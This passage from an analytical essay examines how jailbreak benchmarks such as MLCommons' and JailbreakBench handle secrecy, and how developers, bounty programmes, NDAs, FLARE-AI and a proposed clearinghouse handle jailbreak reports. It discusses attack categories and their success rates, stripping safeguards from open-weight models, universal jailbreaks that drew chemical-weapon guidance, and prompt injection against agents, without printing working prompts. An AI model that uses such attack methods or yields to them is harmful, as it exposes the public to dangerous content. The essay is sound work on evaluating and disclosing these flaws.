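But attackers have an easier way to misuse these same models. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers could strip the safeguards from all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Someone who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak, so the withheld prompts would mainly help people who can't alter a model or who use a copy that someone else hosts.

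MLCommons also treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because it can't recall a prompt after releasing it. Withholding a prompt leaves open the option of releasing it later. MLCommons therefore judged all its material by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical harm.

Its remaining reason for withholding the prompts is that developers could train a model on them, which would raise the model's score even if it were no safer in general. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* compares AI benchmarks to unproctored exams with the same questions every year. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a project that scored 26 benchmarks on how long they stay useful and found a median of 5 out of 100. AILuminate, the general safety test that MLCommons runs with private prompts, scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but at least four of the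 people behind it also co-wrote the jailbreak benchmark, so AILuminate's high score deserves some caution. The low scores for other benchmarks are easier to believe, since most benchmarks publish their questions.

In this field, however, training on the test has some value, because training on known jailbreaks improves protection, as it did for Peng and colleagues' filter. Publishing the prompts would thus spoil the measurement but help the defence. MLCommons wants to tell developers how their models fail in general while protecting the prompts. That is probably enough for a large developer that can generate its own examples, but a small one would have more use for the prompts.

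Keeping the prompts private also doesn't stop developers from preparing for the test. The attacks come from public sources, and MLCommons took the 264 requests from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer can train on both without seeing the benchmark's prompts. This would make the model better at resisting well-known jailbreaks, which is useful, but a good score would then be weak evidence that it can resist unpublished attacks.

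### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

For each hazard, MLCommons considered how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it was reversible. It also asked whether the content has a lawful purpose, whether attackers lack information or physical resources, and how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are. What attackers lack can change the assessment, because another set of instructions adds little if they know what to do but can't get the materials, but may be all they need if only knowledge is stopping them.

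Indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, raised several concerns. The worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and MLCommons considers specialised knowledge the main barrier to causing them. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices suggests that practical skill is also a barrier, but a test of worst realistic harm has to allow for attackers who already have that skill. The models gave unsafe responses to 3.65% of plain weapons requests (seven out of 192) and to 17.85% under attack. MLCommons does not expect ever to publish anything more detailed on this hazard than averages across all the models.

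Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only one of the eleven hazards whose content has no lawful purpose. Unsafe responses rose from 5.21% to 14.78%. Child-safety experts advised MLCommons that results for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to such exploitation. MLCommons now expects to publish these results in a later version, although they could also show offenders which model to choose.

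MLCommons withheld each model's results on all eleven hazards this time because one of its member organisations had proposed a condition that results this sensitive should come with margins of error. The benchmark can't yet supply them, because the judge makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The sample is also small. Each model received 24 plain requests per hazard, so one response changes its unsafe rate by more than four percentage points. Even with a perfect judge, a model that answered all 24 safely could have a true unsafe rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. An unreliable ranking might lead a child-protection charity to trust the wrong model.

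Almost every item on MLCommons' list of considerations concerns harm. Only lawful purpose touches on benefits, and for child sexual exploitation it favoured secrecy. The argument for releasing more came from consulting people outside the project. Shevlane and Dafoe would have made that argument part of the test, by asking what the results would let defenders do that they can't do now. For weapons, the defenders who could act on a model's score are mostly its developer and a few government agencies, and MLCommons can inform them privately. Organisations that deal with child sexual exploitation are more numerous and harder to reach privately. This is a better reason than severity for treating the two hazards differently.

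Other testers publish more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test prompts private, but it reports how often jailbreaks get each of 54 named models to help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the models it tested. Attackers can already use these rankings to look for a weak model.

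MLCommons still has a reason to be more careful than its peers. When a closed model such as Astra or Neon scores badly, its developer can fix it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can improve only the next version.

### JailbreakBench and the case for reproducibility

JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, follows the opposite policy. It uses a fixed set of harmful behaviours and a shared evaluation setup. According to Maple and colleagues, its creators require anyone who submits an attack to release the prompts. Other researchers can then rerun the attack, try it on a new model or dispute the scoring.

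MLCommons benefited from other people's openness, because it built its test from publicly described attacks. It could not reproduce some of the success rates originally reported. Some of the attacks were several years old and may have worked better on the models available then. Studies also defined success differently. One counted any response that wasn't a refusal, while another counted only responses that achieved the harmful aim. MLCommons could discover these problems because the methods were public, but outsiders can't examine its own figures in the same way because it hasn't published its prompts.

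MLCommons measured the judge's error rates on 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses in the main test even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without, so its error rates there must have been different. The labelled responses may have been unusually hard to judge, or they may have come from a different mix of models. Readers can see the mismatch in the published figures, but they need the private records to explain it. The judge's real error rate in the main test is unknown, and the true gap between the results with and without attack could be larger or smaller than 7.57 points.

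The labels also have a weakness, because only one person labelled 819 of the 859 responses. Nine people labelled the other 40 first and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88.

MLCommons also found and reported its own mistake. It meant to exclude any model that had helped to create the attacks, but a version of Qwen 2.5 7B had generated prompts for one attack and was also among the eight models tested. MLCommons had also tuned the attacks on three models, including this one, so the test may have been unfairly hard for it. Maple and colleagues calculate that dropping the attack would not change the model's grade. Readers still have to trust that there were no other mistakes of this kind.

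DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better under attack on average in the MLCommons test, yet the public jailbreak written for its predecessor still works on it. The average covers eleven attacks, so it can be good even if one of them nearly always succeeds. A company that runs the model would want to know whether the public jailbreak was one of the eleven, but it can't tell from the published results.

### Can chosen reviewers replace the public?

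Some benchmarks try to compromise between openness and secrecy. SORRY-Bench controls access to its dataset and releases it in versions, while JBDistill generates fresh prompts so that memorising old ones does not help. MLCommons keeps complete records for trusted reviewers to check, and argues that the method should be open even when the prompts have to stay private. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED similarly advises testers to document their methods and datasets but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

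Reviewers with access could settle several open questions. They could label a sample of responses from the main test to find out how often the judge was wrong, or rerun the attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B. A few competent reviewers may be as good as the public at checking whether the published figures follow from the records, and they may be more thorough than volunteers who look at an open dataset in their spare time.

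So far, one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Maple and colleagues do not name it or give criteria for who counts as a trusted researcher. Members usually have a stake in the results. People from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight models are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but such connections are a good reason to want an outside check. A reviewer whose company builds models could also train them on the prompts, which secrecy is supposed to prevent. The most suitable reviewers would be experts who neither belong to MLCommons nor build models, but the paper mentions no review of the private records by such experts.

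A student without contacts, a small company that makes filters and a critic of MLCommons could all find it hard to get access, though they can still contribute to the tests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* invited researchers to submit new jailbreaks for future versions, and MLCommons plans to let members of the public who qualify write prompts. Neither kind of contribution lets more people check the results.

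Outsiders could try to build a similar test from the public classification and the practice requests, but a different result would be hard to interpret. The trial version in 2025 found an average drop of 19.81 points across 39 text models, compared with 7.57 points a year later. MLCommons warns against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. An outsider who found a drop of 15 points would have the same problem, and neither side could show that the other was wrong without comparing prompts.

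Controlled review can therefore catch errors that reviewers know to look for, as long as someone independent chooses the reviewers and they may publish what they find. It is a poor substitute for unexpected criticism, which usually comes from people no one would think to invite.

### Does withholding known attacks slow anyone?

MLCommons took all the jailbreaks it used from research papers, practitioners' reports and public submissions. A skilled attacker would learn nothing new from a list of the jailbreaks' names, and an unskilled one would learn little more than they could from a literature search.

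To make the finished prompts, MLCommons tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 requests and three models, then kept the settings that worked best. Publishing the prompts would save an attacker that effort, but the average prompt is not very valuable. Across all eight models, it raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points over simply asking, and it made almost no difference on the larger, generally more capable models.

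Attackers would choose prompts that work better than average, though. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for four other categories. MLCommons published those figures, so attackers can already see which kinds of jailbreak to try first. A table showing which prompts worked on which model would help them much more, because they could skip the many prompts that failed. Security is therefore a stronger reason to withhold that table than to withhold the prompts alone. For most of the prompts, the better reason for secrecy is that publishing them would ruin the test.

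That reason weakens as a test gets older. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened, including findings on susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection. MLCommons already plans to replace prompts in its main safety test when they stop distinguishing between models. If it did the same here and published the old prompts, outsiders could use them to check past results and small developers could use them to train their filters. Attackers would gain prompts that work mainly on older models, though open-weight copies of those models will still be available. For prompts about weapons, that may be reason enough to keep even the old ones private.

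## Reporting jailbreaks to developers before the public

MLCommons worked with attacks that others had already published, but someone who discovers a new jailbreak can choose who hears about it first. In the first section's model, the fewest attacks succeeded when the finder told the developer privately and the developer built a defence before anyone else knew. Most software companies accept this arrangement, and finders can expect to publish after an agreed delay. But someone who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to tell, or may have to promise never to publish.

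The essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave is the fullest account of the situation facing people who find jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have an interest in a system that treats finders better, but the companies' own pages confirm most of what they describe.

### Finding someone to tell

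In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 96 had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws specifically. Among the policies that covered AI flaws, 90% accepted reports of ways to copy a model and 71% accepted prompt injections, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks. This may be because a copied model costs the company money and a prompt injection harms its customers, while the victims of a jailbreak are often strangers.

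In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that pays for prompt injections but excludes jailbreaks, and it referred people who find jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. It had earlier told researchers on the reporting platform Bugcrowd that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks, but it isn't obvious where to send them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists one email address, and its bug bounty policy of May 2026 lists another. In January 2026, Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also had a web form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely, which seems too strong if the form was still there in August.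 But on that page Anthropic neither promised a reply nor set terms for publishing.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, announced a programme that pays for reports of flaws in Google's AI products. According to SecurityWeek, it excludes jailbreaks because Google does not consider a reward programme "the right format" for problems with a model's content. Google also argues that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks users to report them inside the product.

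Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' filter did. They also tried Google's reporting tools, a thumbs-down button that brought no acknowledgement and a legal form that warned Google might take no action. Neither let users describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

Google has a reasonable case against paying for jailbreak reports. Research by one of the two essayists found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Paying for each one would be expensive, and Google would learn little from most of them. But it could still read the reports without paying for them.

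Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. Its security contact file lists a separate email address for them. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, although xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously". Someone may have read the report, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know whether a fix was coming or when he could safely publish.

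### What the contract forbids

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for biological jailbreaks, but only from accepted applicants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a confidential set of biological questions. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones".

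OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions. Its NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward, but still required an NDA.

An NDA can also cover a finding that the company thinks is worthless. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a company may disable disclosure, and finders then cannot publish even reports that the company has dismissed as duplicates or irrelevant.

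OpenAI and Anthropic are both more open to publishing software flaws than jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) promises to agree on a disclosure date with the finder once a fix is in place, but this policy excludes jailbreaks. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. It has no such deadline for biological jailbreaks that outsiders find in Claude.

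| Programme | Who may report | Top reward | When the finder may publish | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No date in the published terms | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
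| Anthropic, software flaws | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Varies | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes |

The uncertainty in the last column matters because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. A finder who has signed an NDA with one developer may break it by warning another. Developers may not pass on the warning either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged a disclosure agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

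Strict terms can also lead people to publish jailbreaks, which the terms are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of signing an NDA, and that users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised OpenAI's. The number who would have reported privately under better terms is unknown.

### Who grades the finding

The developer decides how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic grades biological findings at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric, and OpenAI decides whether a partial success deserves a smaller award. FAR.AI has contacts inside most of the leading companies, but even it has no guarantee that a developer will act on its reports or say when it will act.

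Some of the rules are easy to defend. In 2023, Google excluded harmful answers that were already available online, and OpenAI's public bounty now does much the same. This saves reviewers from reading about jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. Other rules are more doubtful. OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time, but an attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

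Developers have reasons to underrate a jailbreak's severity, since a severe one is embarrassing and may require them to pay a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits matters too. They cite legal scholars who warned that a record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, and they point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability before backing away from it. They give no example of a developer that ignored a report for this reason. If they are right, asking companies to answer more reports won't be enough, because each answer adds to the record that plaintiffs could use.

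### Why Anthropic treats biology differently

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing an NDA. They can also warn other affected developers, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic announced the channel when Fable 5 returned from the June shutdown, and Quartz (2026) described it as part of the company's response to the shutdown.

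Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Anthropic to take a model offline over a cyber jailbreak and had done nothing comparable over a biological one. The timing supports their explanation, but there are also good reasons to be stricter about biology. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the maintainer can fix the flaw, and the information loses its value. Instructions for making a pathogen stay useful even after the developer blocks the prompt that produced them. Many companies can also use news of a cyber jailbreak to protect themselves, while few people outside the developers can act on news of a biological one.

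These reasons justify hiding the dangerous answers, the test questions and probably the working prompts. They don't justify requiring a finder to get permission to say, months after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long it took to block. They also don't justify leaving the finder unsure whether they can warn another developer, since the risk is greatest if that developer's model stays exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's preferred NDA is sensible. It would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and report it to governments and other affected developers.

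The two sets of terms may also conflict. A universal jailbreak might produce both exploits and biological instructions, and a finder who has signed the biology NDA would have to ask whether the cyber rules still apply.

### Standard reports and legal protection

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise earlier proposals by 34 specialists in machine learning, law and security. The specialists want everyone who finds a flaw to report it on the same form, which would record the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. The form should also state how often the flaw appears, because the same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on the next.

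They also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Many terms of service prohibit the kind of probing that finds jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) argues that the protection should also cover account bans, which can end a researcher's work faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic already offers a safe harbour to people who report software flaws under its policy, but jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope, so people who find them can't be sure they are protected.

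A safe harbour has to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers once caught. Anthropic's software rules do this by requiring prompt reports, forbidding demands for payment, and limiting exploitation to what is needed to prove the flaw. The last rule is harder to apply to a jailbreak, because showing that one is universal means getting a model to answer many harmful requests. A developer could solve this by supplying a fixed set of test questions, as the biology programmes do.

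### FLARE-AI and its route to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working software version of the standard form. Longpre and colleagues had found that existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and that only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. They designed FLARE-AI with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The finder first states whether harm has already happened, whether someone could use the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and refers the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The software then suggests recipients based on the models the finder names, and sends them the report in a format their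 systems can read. The finder can also download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

People who find jailbreaks could report them to CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that already coordinates reports of software flaws. When a flaw affects several companies' products, CERT/CC contacts each company, helps arrange fixes and then publishes an advisory. Because the finder and CERT/CC are both outside the companies, no single vendor can keep the flaw secret forever. Two people from CERT helped write the FLARE-AI paper, so this route has some support there, but it still depends on AI developers responding.

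There is little evidence yet of how well this works. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had previously found, and their complaints led to clearer wording and better options. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research, and don't say how many jailbreaks developers fixed because of a FLARE-AI report. In a related trial at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants filed reports supported by statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes. This suggests that outsiders can document AI flaws well enough for others to judge them, at least when organisers supply the rules and the panel.

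CERT/CC's methods won't work unchanged for jailbreaks. A software flaw is usually either present or absent in a given version, and users can see which version they have. Longpre and colleagues point out that models have no such clear boundary, and that companies can change a hosted model without telling users. This makes it hard to tell when a jailbreak is fixed. Even if one fails 100 times in a row after an update, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need about 76 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A deadline for fixing jailbreaks would need an agreed success rate and number of trials, and the trials should include reworded versions.

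### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation independent of the developers to handle the whole reporting process. It would check finders' identities, accept reports all year and grade them by a common rubric, with specialists judging whether the answers a jailbreak produces are really dangerous. It would then warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to make fixes. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how often each model fails and how long fixes take.

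Longpre and Appel describe a similar Disclosure Coordination Center, which would also decide when to grant developers more time. CNAS's plan gives much of this work to government agencies. An independent body would be less exposed to the politics that complicated the Fable 5 case, but if it depended on developers for money, it might hesitate to grade their models harshly. The body would also hold working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about any central collection of unfixed flaws, and it is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing by default.

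Software researchers can pressure a slow vendor by threatening to publish when the embargo ends, and if they do publish, customers can stop using the faulty product. But people whom an attacker might harm with a jailbroken chatbot can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription, so publishing the method would put them at risk because of the developer's delay. The clearinghouse could instead use its figures to apply pressure, by reporting that a named developer had left a severe jailbreak open for 90 days without describing how the jailbreak works. Attackers would learn which model to try, but they would still have to find the method.

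### A method that works on many developers' models

If a jailbreak works on models from six developers and the finder tells only one, that developer can fix its own model, but attackers can switch to the other five, as Boko Haram's units could with their several subscriptions. Anthropic's policy encourages finders to report flaws that affect several companies to all of them. Here, that would mean following six procedures, perhaps signing two NDAs, and receiving at least one automated reply. FLARE-AI would reduce the paperwork but not change the contracts. A clearinghouse could reduce the paperwork and also change the contracts if developers accepted its terms in place of their own.

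The six developers don't have to fix a jailbreak on the same day, but publication has to wait for the slowest. A developer that retrains a filter on its own servers reveals only that certain requests no longer work, so the fastest can act at once without giving the method away. By contrast, when Chainguard released the PHP repair early, attackers could study it and work out the flaw.

Having more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the method during the embargo, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with six recipients and 64% with 50, so the clearinghouse should send working prompts only to those who can build a fix. A shop that uses one of the six models in its customer-service chatbot doesn't need the prompt, because it will get the fix from the developer.

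If five developers respond and the sixth doesn't, the clearinghouse could publish the general pattern when the embargo ends and keep the exact wording private. That would help small companies that build filters but aren't on the list, though a skilled attacker could rebuild the prompt and use it on the sixth model. For biology jailbreaks, the clearinghouse should keep even the pattern private while a capable model remains vulnerable. This gives an uncooperative developer some power to delay publication, but the clearinghouse could still name the developer.

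### A method that works on open-weight models

An embargo on a jailbreak of an open-weight model would never end if it lasted until every copy was fixed, because private copies will stay unfixed. The finder can tell the original developer, who may improve the next version, and the companies that host the current one, who can add a filter. Longpre and Appel include hosting services and the websites that distribute models among the recipients of their reports. The embargo should last only as long as the hosts need to add a filter.

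Publishing a jailbreak for an open model after hosts have added a filter against it does less harm than it might seem. People with a private copy can strip the model's safeguards without a jailbreak, and the filter would cover people who use a hosted copy. The main exception is a jailbreak that also works on closed models, whose developers need time to respond too. A finder who tests this alone may violate several companies' terms, so a clearinghouse with permission to run the tests would be useful even for flaws in open models. Biological prompts are another exception, because few members of the public could use them for defence.

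Prompt injection is different because the attacker wants to misuse somebody else's copy of the model, so removing the safeguards from a private copy doesn't help. The victims are the people and companies that run AI agents on open-weight models. No one has a complete list of them, so delaying publication further would leave most of them unaware that they need to act. After a short embargo for the hosts, CERT/CC could publish an advisory that describes the kind of hidden instruction to watch for and which permissions to remove from the agent. The advisory would not need to include a working prompt, and operators could use it to limit the damage without waiting for a new model.
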